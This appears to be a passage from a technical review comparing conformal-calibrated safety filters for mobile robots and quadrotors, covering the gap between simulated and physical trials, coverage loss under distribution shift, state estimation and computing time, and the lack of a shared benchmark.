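Dixit and colleagues used computer models of real furniture to make the simulation realistic. But their calibration rooms held one to five chairs, while the physical layouts held four to eight and included narrow paths and deliberately hidden chairs. The detector is more likely to make a large error when there are more chairs. If errors on different chairs were independent, doubling the number of chairs would reduce 85% coverage to 0.85², or about 72%.

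The calibrated robot had no collisions in 100 simulated rooms but failed in three of 30 physical runs. If the two tests had been equally hard, all three failures would have fallen in the physical runs only about 1% of the time. The physical test was therefore probably harder, but the results don't show whether this was due to the layouts or to a difference between simulated and real sensing.

In principle, 30 real rooms are enough for direct calibration. At 85% coverage and 99% confidence, the engineer would use the largest of the 30 scores. Measuring each score is slow because the method uses 2,000 viewpoints per room. At five seconds per viewpoint, one room would take almost three hours. A faster check is to record whether the bound holds at each viewpoint the robot visits during its trials. This tests the bound even when an error causes no collision, but only along the robot's path.

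Feldman and colleagues built their simulator from images of the actual test room, so the simulated and real obstacles were the same. They attribute the threshold crossings to differences between the simulation and the real drone, such as in low-level flight control and state estimation. In a separate simulation, they changed how often the drone started on each side of a room. The miss rate stayed near the 5% target as long as the calibration data included failures on both sides, but rose significantly when one side was missing.

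They also give a formula for the loss of coverage, based on the total-variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. With a distance of 0.1 and 52 flagged flights, the formula allows coverage to fall from 90.4% to about 72%. This is pessimistic, because coverage can fall by at most the distance, here 10 percentage points, and so stays above 80%. But estimating the distance requires examples of unsafe real flights, which calibration in simulation is meant to avoid.

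### Motion capture and computing time

A physical trial can be easier than deployment if motion capture supplies the robot's state, because the trial then does not test the errors of an onboard estimator. The table also includes *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which tests a quadrotor filter without a conformal bound.

| Trial | Source of the robot's state | Computing |
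|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Onboard camera and motion sensors | Onboard; about 0.5 s per plan |
| Seo and colleagues | Two cameras and the arm's own sensors | Under 0.1 s per prediction on a desktop computer |
| Feldman and colleagues | Motion capture | Desktop computer away from the drone |
| Pan and colleagues | Motion capture | Filter at 100 Hz, error bound at 10 Hz, model at 2 Hz |
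| *Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* | Motion capture at 240 Hz | Onboard at 250 Hz |

Dixit and colleagues used motion capture only to record where the chairs were and to fit the robot's dynamics beforehand. During the trials the robot estimated its own position, so errors in that estimate could affect the outcome. At top speed, the robot covers 40 cm while it computes a plan.

Pan and colleagues run the slow learning separately from the fast filter, so the filter never has to wait for a new model. In a sudden gust, however, it may use a model that is half a second old. The error bound updates five times as often as the model, so the margin can grow before the next model is ready.

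### The lack of a shared test

The studies use different tasks, even for similar drones. *LBA-CBF* (2026), which uses no conformal bound, tests a small Crazyflie quadrotor near a single cylinder, first in wind and then with a swinging payload whose rope the researchers cut in flight. Pan and colleagues test their drone with two obstacles and a different path. *Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* reports three flights among nine cylinders. Differences in their outcomes could come from the filter, the wind, the obstacles or the vehicle.

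The studies also define failure differently. In a hallway flight in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the drone met all the original safety constraints, but the combined barrier value fell slightly below zero several times. That flight counts as a failure if the criterion is leaving the certified safe set, but not if it is a collision.

A shared test would need a fixed rule for generating random layouts, a common definition of failure and enough runs to check the guaranteed rate. It would also need runs with the filter's margin set to zero and with a simple fixed margin, since a robot that avoids every obstacle may have been able to do so without calibration.
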